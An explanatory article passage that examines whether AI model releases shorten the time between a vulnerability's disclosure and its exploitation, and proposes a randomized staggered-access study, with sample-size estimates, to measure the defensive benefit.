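If AI helps attackers more than defenders, attacks might follow disclosure more quickly. Mayoral-Vilches cites data on 3,549 vulnerability-exploit pairs from ten sources.

| Year | Median time from disclosure to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 days |
| 2021 | 68 days |
| 2023 | 5.3 days |
| 2025 | 0 days |

Among flaws for which somebody made an exploit, the share with one on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%. The data leave out all other flaws, so they don't show that attackers use half of all flaws immediately.

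Most of the fall happened by 2023, when language models were far less capable at security work. The releases of 2026 can't have caused it, though they could make an existing problem worse. A median of zero can also show little further change, so researchers will need other measures. Two more useful ones would be the time from a patch's release to the first successful attack and the number of machines still unpatched at that point.

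The evidence from 2026 consists mainly of individual cases. In April attackers began quietly probing a flaw in cPanel, software for managing web hosting, 17 days before its disclosure. In its field notes on the attacks, rfxn describes a 72-hour surge after a public exploit appeared. The first known PHP2Shell attempt came four days before disclosure, and most of the firewall break-ins came two or three days after.

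In both cases, attackers had started exploiting the flaw before most defenders knew about it. Faster patching would have helped against the later surge but not the earliest attacks. For those, defenders need to find the flaw before attackers do, or limit what an intruder can reach. However, these two cases became known partly because they were serious, and attackers may exploit a typical flaw much later or not at all.

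### The missing comparison

None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the releases. If a partner installs patches faster after getting access to a model, the model may have helped, or the partner's managers may have spent more on security because of news about AI attacks. Comparing partners with other organisations isn't much better, because developers choose partners that already have skilled staff.

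A staggered rollout could provide the comparison. For example, a developer could approve a group of similar organisations, then draw lots to decide which get access immediately and which get it six months later. The outcome could be the share of organisations in each group that install a critical patch within two weeks.

| Group | Before the rollout | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
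| Access in January | 40% | 67% | 27 points |
| Access in July | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The January group improved by 27 points and the July group improved by 10 without the model, so 17 points is a better estimate of the model's effect than 27. Drawing lots makes the groups likely to be similar in ways that nobody has measured, such as how much their managers care about security.

The number of organisations needed depends on the outcome being measured. At the usual 5% significance level, and with the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs roughly 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)² organisations, where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates. Detecting the difference between 67% and 50% takes about 130 organisations per group. If access halves the share of organisations that suffer a serious break-in within six months, from 2% to 1%, detecting the difference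 takes about 2,300 per group.

A programme the size of Project Glasswing, which has about 200 partners, would therefore be a little too small for the patching comparison and far too small to measure prevented break-ins. OpenAI's access programme is meant to be much larger, so patching would be easier to study there. Developers could also hire testers to attack both groups with permission, which would produce results much sooner than waiting for criminals to attack them.

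Developers already make applicants wait when they lack the staff to review them or the computing power to serve them. In those cases, drawing lots among equally urgent applicants would add little harm, even if those delayed include a hospital that the model would probably help. The developer could exempt anyone facing an attack.

Such a study would still miss some effects. When one partner fixes a flaw in Linux, the organisations on the waiting list get the patch too, so the comparison would understate the benefit. For shared software, it would be better to choose at random which open-source projects get access, then compare how long serious flaws stay unfixed in each group. Attackers might also move from protected organisations to those still waiting, which would make the benefit look larger than it was.

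A staggered rollout would reveal even less about the harm from open release. Once a developer publishes code or a model's parameters, attackers can use them against both groups from the same day. The developer could still stagger support, such as credits, training or engineers' time, and learn whether it helps defenders use the published code or model.
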